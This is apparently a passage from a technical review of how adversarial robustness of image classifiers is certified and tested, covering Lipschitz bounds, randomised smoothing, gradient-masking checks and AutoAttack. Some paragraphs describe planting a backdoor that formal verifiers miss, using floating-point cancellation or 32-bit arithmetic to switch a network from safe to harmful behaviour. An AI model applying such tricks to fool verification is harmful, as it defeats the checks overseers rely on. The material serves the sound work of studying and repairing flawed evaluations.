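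Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, made the layer-by-layer approach work on AlexNet and VGG-16, two large image classifiers. For each layer, they find the ReLUs that cannot switch on within the region and leave them out of the calculation. They report certified distances orders of magnitude larger than those from the global product.

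### Randomised smoothing

The methods so far analyse a network's weights. *Randomised smoothing* needs only its output labels, but it certifies a different model. Given a base classifier $F$, the smoothed classifier returns the label that $F$ gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the input. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if $F$ returns label $c$ with probability at least $p > 1/2$ under this noise, the smoothed classifier returns $c$ for every perturbation with

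$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Perturbing the input shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the probability of $c$ falls most when the base classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. For that classifier, a shift of length $r$ lowers the probability from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which reaches one half at $r = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. This is the certified radius, because the probability stays at least as high for every other base classifier with the same $p$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 1.16.

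Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a real network, so the evaluator counts the network's labels on noisy copies of the image and calculates a lower confidence bound on $p$. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) follows the usual practice of 100,000 copies and a failure probability of at most 0.001. That probability applies to each image, so up to one certificate in a thousand may be false on average. Even if all 100,000 labels agree, the bound on $p$ is 0.99993, which limits the radius to $3.81\sigma$.

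On the staircase classifier with $\sigma = 0.01$, about 69 per cent of noisy copies get the correct label. The formula then gives a radius of 0.005, which equals the minimum distortion, and the confidence bound would typically reduce it to about 0.0049. Plain CLEVER returns its cap on the same model.

Sampling works here because $p$ is an average of zeros and ones, and the statistical error in such an average depends only on the number of samples, not on the classifier. CLEVER requires the largest gradient in the region, and no number of samples can rule out a larger one at a point that was not sampled.

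The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to $F$ itself. Suppose $F$ gives the wrong label only in a sliver a ten-millionth wide right beside the input. The sliver hardly affects the average, so the smoothed classifier can have a large certified radius even though $F$ mislabels every input in the sliver. The guarantee therefore holds only if the deployed system takes the vote, which requires many runs of $F$ for each prediction.

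### Measured errors in sampled estimates

Exact methods can also check CLEVER's estimates of the Lipschitz constant $L$, which inflate the score when they are too low. Jordan and Dimakis compared estimates from several methods with exact values from their program LipMIP, which extends the on-and-off encoding to a network's gradients. They made the comparison on two sets of networks. One set had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST, and the other used synthetic data with ten inputs.

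| Method | Result | Error in $L$, MNIST | Time, MNIST | Error in $L$, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | Lower bound | −42.0% | 0.33 s | −32.7% |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37.0% | 20.6 s | +28.5% |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0 | 69.2 s | 0 |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | Upper bound | +39.4% | 0.23 s | +362.4% |
| FastLip (interval arithmetic) | Upper bound | +63.4% | 0.002 s | +388.1% |
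| Product of layer norms | Upper bound | +212.7% | under 0.001 s | +997.0% |

An estimate 37 per cent too low makes the score 59 per cent larger than the theorem's bound. The score may still be below the minimum distortion, because that bound is loose. On the synthetic networks the estimate was too high, which would make the score 22 per cent too small.

CLEVER's extrapolation from batch maxima removed little of the sampling error on MNIST, where taking the largest sampled gradient was only 5 points worse. On the synthetic networks, it overestimated the constant. The linear relaxation gave a proved bound on the MNIST networks about ninety times faster than CLEVER gave an estimate. The relaxation would certify 72 per cent of the distance that the exact constant allows on MNIST, but only 22 per cent on the synthetic networks. Jordan and Dimakis also found that the estimation methods' absolute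 errors grew during training, so tests on untrained networks may understate the errors on trained ones.

Zhou and colleagues found much smaller errors in networks with one input and one hidden layer, trained to fit a curve through eleven data points. They computed $L$ for inputs between −5 and 5 with a method that tracks every rounding error. CLEVER's estimates were about 1 per cent too low on average, which would inflate a score by the same amount.

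Some estimates were outliers, however. For a network with 3,000 hidden units, CLEVER estimated $L$ at about 127 after 251 epochs of training but below 4 at every other epoch examined. The validated value was 2.446. A sampled slope cannot be steeper than the true maximum, so the error must have come from the fitted curve. It would make a robustness score about 52 times too small. Understating robustness is harmless, but the error shows that the fit can fail badly even with a single input.

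Neither study tested a network with masked gradients, so their figures measure CLEVER's error without masking and give no upper bound on how much masking could inflate a score.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

All the proofs above assume exact arithmetic, so Goodfellow's remark that every computed function is a staircase does apply to them. Zhou and colleagues chose a region of radius $10^{-7}$ where two ReLUs switch in a tiny network. LipMIP and two other programs based on valid theory returned 0.041 for $L$, when the true value was 0.323. Dividing a margin by 0.041 would give a distance almost eight times too large. The errors disappeared when the region was large enough, and were below 0.00001% on an MNIST network with a radius of 0.001.

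Jia and Rinard looked for such errors in MIPVerify's certificates. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify it, then had the verifier find the allowed perturbation that brought the margin closest to zero. Around that point, they tried random changes of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per pixel, looking for one where rounding errors made the margin negative. They tested five convolution implementations on CPUs and GPUs. In 82 of 320 cases, they found a misclassified image within the budget that the verifier had certified as safe. The success rate depended heavily on the software. On CIFAR-10, the search succeeded in 25 of 32 cases with a fast convolution method that has larger rounding errors, and in 6 of 32 with another method on the same kind of processor.

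These false certificates were for images that the attackers had placed almost exactly at the limit of what the verifier could certify. They show that the guarantee can fail, but not that an ordinary certified photograph is likely to have an adversarial example.

An attacker who also designs the network can do far more, as Zombori and colleagues showed by building one with a unit that computes $\omega - \omega + 1$, where $\omega$ is at least $2^{54}$. Computed from left to right, this equals 1. If the optimisation program inside MIPVerify adds the 1 to $\omega$ first, 64-bit arithmetic rounds it away and the result is 0. The unit then appears to be off for every input, so the verifier does not account for its effect when it is on. With each of three optimisation programs and every setting tested, MIPVerify reported that an input had no adversarial example when one existed.

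A weight this large would look suspicious, so Zombori and colleagues spread it over 20 or 50 layers as a product of ordinary-looking weights. The attack still worked in nearly all cases at $\omega = 2^{54}$ and in every case at larger values. They also describe using the unit as a backdoor in a normal digit classifier. A slightly bright pixel in the top left corner activates the backdoor, but verification gives the same result as for the original network.

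### Rounding in smoothing certificates

Randomised smoothing needs no optimisation program, but it has to add noise in floating-point arithmetic. Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier that subtracts a fixed number $a$ from its input, adds $a$ back, and returns 1 if the result equals the input and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1. Because of rounding, it returns 1 for nearly all inputs made by adding noise to $a$, but for only 46 per cent of those made by adding noise to 0.

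With $a = 210/255$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothed label at $a$ is 1, and the usual procedure certifies that label within a distance of 1.26. The certificate is wrong, because the smoothed label at 0, which is 0.82 away, is 0. More samples would not help, because the theorem relies on the noise distributions around nearby inputs overlapping, and rounding removes part of that overlap.

Almost none of the overlap may be left for a whole image, even when most of it survives for each pixel value. With $\sigma = 1$, Voráček and Hein found, for every brightness level from 5/255 upwards, a shift of at most 2/255 that left less than 99 per cent of the original level's noisy values also obtainable from the shifted level. If half of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values shift like this, a noisy copy of the original has less than one chance in five million of also being a possible noisy copy of the shifted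 image, so a classifier can tell which image the noise was added to. They proved that one can build a classifier with certificates of radius 3 for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each of which has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They designed this classifier to produce false certificates, and found no substantial difference between sound and ordinary certificates on the normal classifiers they tested. Their sound version of smoothing assumes only a source of fair coin flips, and for quantised inputs such as images it takes essentially as long as the usual procedure.

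### How these failures differ from masking, and how to repair them

A false certificate and a masked gradient both make a model look more robust than it is, but for different reasons. A masked gradient is a poor guide to how the model's output changes, and this can happen even in exact arithmetic, as Goodfellow's ramps show. A false certificate comes from a proof about a slightly different function from the one the computer evaluates, so better gradients would not correct it, and an attack with BPDA or random restarts might not reveal it.

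A sound verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its ranges always contain the exact values. Interval propagation and linear relaxation are easy to adapt in this way. Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a safety margin, for instance by verifying a budget of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because a designer can make a network amplify rounding errors by any amount. Voráček and Hein expect rounding to matter little for networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, because such networks do not amplify the errors. Zombori and colleagues propose defending against their own attack by changing the weights very slightly, which presumably works because the two huge terms no longer cancel exactly.

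Careful rounding inside the verifier is not enough if the deployed program computes something different from what the verifier analysed. Suppose a unit adds $2^{25}$ and 1 and then subtracts $2^{25}$. The result is 1 in exact arithmetic and in 64-bit arithmetic, but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. A designer could use this unit to switch a network from safe to harmful behaviour whenever it runs in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier that correctly analyses the network in exact arithmetic would certify it, because the network is safe in exact arithmetic. Changing the order of the additions can have the same effect, and different processors may use different orders.

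The proof must therefore cover the arithmetic of the deployed system, including its precision and every order of addition it might use. Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results apply to, since a faster convolution method or a shorter number format can invalidate a certificate. Verifying with exact fractions would remove the verifier's errors, but the result would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. They knew of no deep learning library that offers this.

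They also suggest quantising the network itself. If every activation is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight a multiple of $s_1$, each exact sum is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. As long as the accumulated rounding error stays below $s_0 s_1 / 2$, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value on any processor. However, quantising makes the network a step function, whose gradients are zero almost everywhere. A plain gradient attack would therefore fail whether or not the network was robust, but exact verification could determine whether it was, both for the network as modelled in the proof and for the program that runs it.

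## Tests that reveal gradient masking

Exact verification is too slow for most image classifiers, so evaluators have to rely on attacks. When an attack fails, they need to know whether the model is robust or the attack missed an adversarial example. Most available checks compare the attack with another that should do worse.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. One is that a one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an iterative one such as PGD. An iterative attack can correct its direction at every step, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local optimum. Another is that a black-box attack beats white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can also run the black-box attack, so knowing more about the model cannot be a disadvantage.

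An attack with no limit on the size of the change should succeed on every image, because it could turn the image into a photograph of something else. If the model still classifies some images correctly, the attack is failing. If a gradient attack finds no adversarial example within a size limit but a search of 100,000 or more random points there does, the gradient attack is doing worse than random search. Accuracy should also fall sharply when the limit is made much larger, because the larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does and many more.

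Gomes's CIFAR-10 results can be used to check for all these signs except random sampling. The table gives the accuracy of four defended networks. SPSA is a black-box attack, and AutoAttack serves as the best available measure of robustness.

| Defence | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Gowal and co-authors | 68.0% | 65.0% | 37.0% | 0% | 70.0% | 61.5% |
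| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 0% |

Doubling the perturbation budget lowered the first network's accuracy by 28 points but the Adversarial Interpolation network's by only 3.5, and PGD with an unlimited budget still failed on 4 per cent of the latter's images. Of the four signs of gradient masking, Feature Scatter clearly shows only the weak response to a larger budget. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of the weight updates during training, shows none of the four. Yet AutoAttack found an adversarial example for every image when run on the network trained with clipping, including the 11.5 per cent that PGD had missed.

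The signs also don't detect the networks that collapsed during one-step training, because PGD does better than FGSM on them, which is the normal result. Gomes therefore adds another sign, a large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks. But an ordinary undefended ResNet-18 kept 43 per cent accuracy under FGSM and none under PGD, so a gap alone does not show that a defence masks its gradients.

Random sampling is the least sensitive of the five tests. For 100,000 random points to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting a region of adversarial examples, that region must fill at least 0.003 per cent of the allowed volume. Adversarial examples for images usually fill far less.

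### Attacks that do not use gradients

*Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation*, or SPSA, estimates the gradient from differences between outputs. It draws a vector $\Delta$ whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, runs the model at two points on either side of the input, and computes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(x+\alpha\Delta, y) - L(x-\alpha\Delta, y)}{2\alpha}\,\Delta.$$

If the loss is smooth and $\alpha$ is small, the fraction is close to $\sum_j g_j\Delta_j$, where $g$ is the true gradient. Multiplying by $\Delta_i$ gives

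$$\hat{g}_i \approx g_i + \sum_{j\neq i} g_j\,\Delta_j\Delta_i.$$

The terms in the sum average to zero because the signs are independent, so the estimate is correct on average but very noisy. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels with gradient components of equal size, the typical error in one component is $\sqrt{783}$, or about 28, times the size of the component. Averaging 16 estimates reduces the error to about 7 times the size of the component, but a step along the sign of the average still moves each pixel in the right direction only about 56 per cent of the time.

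SPSA can work on a model with no usable gradient if $\alpha$ is large enough. On the one-dimensional staircase classifier from earlier, whose label changes just above 0.5, the slope at 0.495 is zero. With $\alpha = 0.01$, SPSA compares the margins at 0.505 and 0.485 and estimates a slope of −100, which is too steep but has the right sign. With $\alpha = 0.001$, both points lie on the same step and the estimate is zero.

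The Square attack, the random search in AutoAttack, does not estimate the slope. It picks a random square in the image, changes the colours inside it by as much as the budget allows, and keeps the change if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the other classes. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. On the staircase with a budget of 0.01, it would try 0.485 or 0.505 and succeed once it tried 0.505.

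Both attacks need scores that respond to changes in the input. If a saturated softmax returns a probability of exactly 1 at both points that SPSA compares, the cross-entropy is zero at both, so the estimated gradient is also zero. SPSA on cross-entropy would fail on the ballot classifiers for much the same reason as PGD.

*Decision-based attacks* avoid this problem because they use only the label. They start from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as a photograph of another class, and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. On the staircase, an attack that starts at 0.9 and halves its distance to 0.495 six times reaches 0.501, which the model still misclassifies. For an image, the attack must also move sideways along the boundary to find a closer point, which can take thousands of queries. Random defences make this search harder because the label near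 the boundary changes from run to run.

If a gradient-free attack lowers accuracy further than PGD does, PGD has missed some adversarial examples, but a small difference need not mean that PGD greatly overstated robustness. On a network trained with PGD examples of size 16/255, Gomes measured 36 per cent accuracy under SPSA and 38 per cent under PGD at 8/255, and AutoAttack lowered accuracy only to 33 per cent.

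If the gradient-free attack does worse than PGD, the result is weak evidence about masking, because gradient-free attacks are usually weaker. Both attacks can also fail on the same defense. On Adversarial Interpolation, SPSA and PGD gave accuracies within half a point of each other, and both overstated the defense's accuracy by at least 34 points. The public leaderboard RobustBench flags an evaluation as potentially flawed when the Square attack beats the gradient attacks, but the absence of a flag is likewise weak evidence that there is no masking.

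### Masking in one family of kernel machines

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used SPSA to check a large comparison of classifiers. A kernel machine scores an input by its similarity to each training example, and a *random feature classifier* approximates this by passing the input through thousands of randomly chosen waves and fitting a linear classifier to the results. They tested several kinds of kernel machine and two neural networks, mainly on three sets of small greyscale images. SPSA did worse than PGD on every family except random feature classifiers based on the Laplacian kernel. These are the accuracies of one such classifier, with 50,000 features, on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters:

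| Budget | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.43% | 89.43% |
| 1/255 | 87.22% | 77.11% |
| 4/255 | 85.84% | 56.25% |
| 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20/255 | 81.08% | 8.55% |
| 55/255 | 59.37% | 8.04% |

Judged by PGD, this classifier appears highly robust. Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the frequencies of the random waves, which for the Laplacian kernel come from a distribution with many extreme values. For a wave $\sin(wx)$, the SPSA difference equals the true derivative multiplied by

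$$\frac{\sin(w\alpha)}{w\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.001$, the value used for most of their budgets, this factor is 0.998 for $w = 100$ but about 0.05 in magnitude for $w = 10{,}000$. Fast ripples that reverse within a tiny distance dominate the exact gradient, while SPSA largely filters them out and follows the slower trend. Classifiers based on the Gaussian kernel have fewer extreme frequencies. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, one of these classifiers kept 42.91 per cent accuracy under PGD and 49.19 per cent under SPSA at 8/255.

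For the other families, Yadav and colleagues conclude that there was no masking because SPSA was the weaker attack, but their results do not support such a firm conclusion. They averaged only 16 estimates per SPSA gradient, or 32 for one type of model. For a Gaussian support vector machine on FashionMNIST, SPSA left 77.25 per cent accuracy at 8/255, compared with 50.67 under PGD. Masking could have inflated the PGD figure by 26 points and SPSA would still have looked weaker. Both attacks also used cross-entropy, so saturation could have affected both.

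### A defence that passed all five tests

Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs might not cover every case. Researchers nevertheless began to treat a model that showed none of the signs as free of obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that did so and give a counterexample.

Their example is *parametric noise injection* (PNI), a 2019 defence by Rakin, He and Fan. It adds Gaussian noise to the network's weights or to the outputs of its layers,

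$$\tilde{v}_i = v_i + \alpha_i\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the values $v_i$ in that layer and the network learns the scale $\alpha_i$ during adversarial training. The 2019 paper reported none of the five signs, and Popovic and colleagues rely on that report instead of repeating the tests.

They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise, using adversarial training in both cases. They then attacked it with ten-step PGD from five random starts, first with one noise draw per gradient and then with EOT, averaging 25 draws. They also tested DeiT-S, a transformer, on all 1,000 classes with five draws. The table shows the version with noise on the weights and one learned scale per layer:

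| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |

Under plain PGD, the noise appeared to add almost 5 points to the ResNet-50's accuracy at the smaller budget, but with EOT, the noisy network did worse than the same network without noise. All five ResNet-50 versions that Popovic and colleagues trained showed this pattern at both budgets.

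The drop from 70.26 to 62.70 per cent is good evidence of masking, because only the gradient estimate changed. It is less certain that the noise harmed the network. If an image counted as misclassified when any of the five starts succeeded, the noisy network had five chances to misclassify it by chance, a disadvantage the noiseless network didn't have.

The five signs miss PNI because the noise weakens the attack without breaking it. On the noisy ResNet-50 at 2/255, FGSM left 77.60 per cent accuracy, so PGD still beat FGSM. An attack that uses noisy gradients can also beat a black-box attack, or reduce accuracy to zero with an unlimited budget, while missing many adversarial examples near the edge of a small budget. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with EOT to the list, but note that this may not catch every case either.

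### Measuring masking directly

The five signs give yes-or-no answers, whereas Gomes wanted a number that shows how strongly a network masks its gradients. He computed five, each averaged over test images:

- *FGSM–PGD similarity* is the cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and ten-step PGD produce. It is low when the first gradient is a poor guide to the final direction.
- *PGD collinearity* is the average cosine similarity between the perturbations of consecutive PGD steps.
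- *Linearisation error* measures how badly the gradient at the original image predicts the class score at a perturbed one, relative to the actual score.
- *Gradient norm* is the length of the loss gradient. Gomes expected a long gradient in a defended network to indicate a jagged loss.
- *Robustness information* compares the direction of the gradient at the image with its direction at the nearest point that an attack called DeepFool finds on the decision boundary.

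The two cosine measures between attack directions worked best, and robustness information worked worst. Some of the results at 8/255 were:

| Network | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity | Linearisation error | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.85 | 0.068 |
| PGD-trained | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.020 |
| FGSM-trained, collapsed | 0.07 | 0.06 | 3.37 | 0.397 |
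| Gradient clipping | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4.63 | 0.101 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.97 | 0.022 |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.01 | 0.021 |

The collapsed network is easy to tell from the PGD-trained one, but the undefended network scores just as badly on similarity. A low score therefore shows that the gradient changes direction quickly, but not whether this hides adversarial examples from PGD. The measures are most useful for Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, where PGD gave a misleading result. On FGSM–PGD similarity, both scored well above the collapsed network but below every defence without signs of masking, the lowest of which scored 0.58.

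Gomes acknowledges that the scores depend on the architecture, so an evaluator first needs a robust network of the same design for comparison. All his networks were ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and none had a staircase or random layers. Cosine similarity is undefined when a gradient is zero. A saturated network would have a very short gradient, which would count as a good sign under this approach.

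*Geometry Is Not Robustness* reports similar quantities along the whole path of an attack. Its experiments use three versions of a small convolutional network trained on FashionMNIST, one trained normally and two trained with PGD examples of size 0.1 and 0.2. The measurements cover 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images per network, and include the loss, the cosine similarity between successive gradients and the step at which the predicted label first changed.

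The two adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35 and 68.24 per cent. The study concludes that loss curves do not reliably reveal differences in robustness. However, it recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the networks were about equally robust, with accuracies of 72.98 and 75.26 per cent, so one would expect similar curves.

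The gradient directions are more informative. At the first step, their average similarity was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, although the second was at least as robust at both budgets. If its PGD accuracy reflects its true robustness, gradients can change direction sharply without masking. The study did not use AutoAttack to check that accuracy, and it included no network known to mask its gradients.

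It found that the number of steps before the label changed separated the networks best. But this measure cannot detect masking by itself, because an attack that follows useless gradients also takes many steps or never succeeds.

### Indicators of a failed attack

Instead of measuring the network, one can inspect the attack. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, define six automatic checks and attach a repair to each:

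| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient at the input is zero or cannot be computed | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001 | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example on the way but returns a later point that is not one | Return the best point found |
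| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the substitute that the attack used but not the real model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no limit on the change | A different loss |

The evaluator computes the first two indicators before the attack and the next three afterwards. If the attack still fails and the evaluator has found no fault with these five, the evaluator runs the attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Silent success, in which an attack finds an adversarial example but reports failure, is caused by a programming error in the attack rather than a property of the model. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries.

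They tested the indicators on seven defences with 100 images each. The original attacks left between 32 and 95 per cent accuracy, and the repaired attacks left at most 9 per cent. For an ensemble defence, the original attack used ten steps of PGD and left 48 per cent accuracy, and the incomplete-optimisation indicator was active on every image. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to zero. The highest figure after repair, 9 per cent, was for k-winners-take-all, a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Two indicators were still active on this defence after the repairs, so its true robust accuracy may be lower. No indicator triggered on an undefended network or on an adversarially trained one that kept 48 per cent accuracy.

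Running an automatic attack instead of checking for these faults would have given results that depended on the loss function. APGD with cross-entropy left defensive distillation at 99 per cent accuracy, while APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to zero. Against a defence that detects and rejects adversarial inputs, accuracy was 3 per cent with cross-entropy and 68 per cent with DLR.

Pintor and colleagues chose most of the seven defences because they were already known to have flawed evaluations. The experiment shows that the indicators can detect known kinds of failure, but it does not measure how often they miss other kinds. Pintor and colleagues did not test PNI. The unstable-predictions indicator might flag it, because the noise changes the loss on every run, but only if the change reaches the 10 per cent threshold.

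An active indicator does not prove that a model masks its gradients. Pintor and colleagues examined six published robust models, and on each of them an attack with no limit on perturbation size failed for at least two of the ten images tested. They call these evaluations unreliable, but did not repair the attacks to see whether accuracy would fall. Gomes's PGD without a limit fooled one of the six, an adversarially trained network by Carmon and co-authors, on every image, so the earlier failures on that model were probably due to the attack's settings. The suspicion was justified for another of the six, which uses MMA training. The two versions of APGD left it at 47 and 49 per cent accuracy, but the ensemble in Yu and colleagues' tests reduced it to 39.76 per cent.

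A positive result from any of these checks shows that something is wrong with the evaluation, but the evaluator still has to find the cause. A negative result proves nothing about the model. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can reveal known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

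## Judging a claimed defence

One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but proving the claim requires showing that no attack can succeed. Athalye and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry between breaking and building defences. A failed attack supports a claim only if it would probably have succeeded against an ineffective defence.

Suppose that one new defence in ten works, and that a weak attack misses the flaw in 80 per cent of the others. A defence that survives this attack has a 12 per cent chance of being sound, barely more than the initial 10 per cent. If an attack designed for each defence misses the flaw in only 10 per cent of the flawed defences, the chance rises to 53 per cent. Running the weak attack on more images would not help much, because the attack tends to fail for the same reason on all of them.

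### What a credible claim includes

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim: 90 per cent accuracy against a white-box attacker who may change the input by up to 0.031 in $\ell_\infty$. If the designers left out the norm, the budget or the attacker's knowledge, nobody could prove them wrong. Even the complete claim doesn't cover other kinds of change. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each. The models did worse than random guessing when judged by the most damaging attack.

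The threat model should also be realistic. Athalye and colleagues argue that the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model. They reject artificial limits on computation, such as a cap below several thousand attack steps. If an attack succeeds equally often against two defences but takes one second on the first and ten on the second, they do not consider the second more robust.

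Other researchers need the code, and preferably the trained weights, to check a claim. Complete code was available for only four of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues studied in 2018. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

The designers should then try an *adaptive attack*, designed after the defence is fully specified and with knowledge of how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because researchers tuned them on earlier defences and they may work poorly on a new one. A test without adaptation is therefore "of very limited utility". If the designers change their defence after testing it with an adaptive attack, they need to design a new attack. Athalye and colleagues compare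 the final adaptive attack to measuring a model's accuracy on held-out test data.

An evaluator should also show that more steps, restarts or random draws no longer lower the accuracy, but such a plateau is not sufficient evidence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps with several fixed step sizes and found that the loss tended to level off below what a better method reached. The evaluator therefore has to vary the step size and the loss function as well as the number of steps.

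Finally, the result should count the worst outcome for each input over all attacks. Let $s_a(x)$ be 1 if the model still classifies $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ inputs,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a s_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x s_a(x).$$

When a defence is tested against several attacks, the accuracy to report is the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack, because an attacker can choose a different method for each image. Accuracy under the single best attack can be higher. If two attacks each make the model misclassify four images out of ten, and no image is misclassified under both, accuracy is 60 per cent under either attack alone but only 20 per cent when each image is tested against both.

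### The 2018 re-test

Athalye and colleagues examined nine white-box defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. The result fits the history of broken defences that NIST describes in its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning.

Local intrinsic dimensionality, one of the seven, detects adversarial examples from an input's distances to its neighbours, and its designers said they did not intend it as a defence. It missed adversarial examples on which the classifier was highly confident, even when the attacker took no account of the detector. That attack did not need the detector's gradients, so its success is not evidence that those gradients were masked.

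The two defences outside the seven both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy claimed for either. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.031, but the other defence, cascade adversarial training, kept only about 15 per cent at half that budget. Its claim held up because its designers had used a strong attack and reported the low figure. The re-test therefore checked whether the claims were accurate, not whether the defences were strong.

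### AutoAttack

Designing an attack for every defence takes time and skill. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without choosing settings. They blamed many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size and on the cross-entropy loss, and also thought that evaluators relied too heavily on one kind of attack. AutoAttack therefore runs four:

- *APGD with cross-entropy* is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75 per cent of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.
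- *APGD with a targeted DLR loss* uses the logit ratio introduced earlier and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- *FAB* uses the gradients of the logits to look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- *Square* is the gradient-free random search described earlier, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Aiming an attack at particular classes can lower the measured accuracy considerably. On a CIFAR-10 network with MMA training, accuracy was 50.26 per cent under the untargeted DLR attack and 41.74 per cent under the targeted version.

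Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. The accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used PGD with 180 restarts. In nine tests of random defences, accuracy was always lower than reported, and by more than 10 points in seven tests. These are some of the results for deterministic models:

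| Defence and dataset | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and co-authors, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Atzmon and co-authors, CIFAR-10 | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry), CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
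| Certified training, MNIST | 96.38% | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% | 93.96% |

Three of the four attacks fail badly on at least one of these models. The cross-entropy attack barely lowers the first model's accuracy, and FAB finds no adversarial examples for k-winners-take-all, leaving its accuracy at 79.28 per cent, the same as on clean images. The DLR attack was the most reliable, coming within 12 points of the best single attack on all 49 models.

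The second row shows that a network can mask its gradients even when its reported robustness is only slightly too high. Croce and Hein found that nearly all of this network's cross-entropy gradients were zero, and that dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work. Yet the reported accuracy was only 3 points too high. Many of the other models lost between 2 and 6 points, but a more thorough search could explain drops of that size even without masking.

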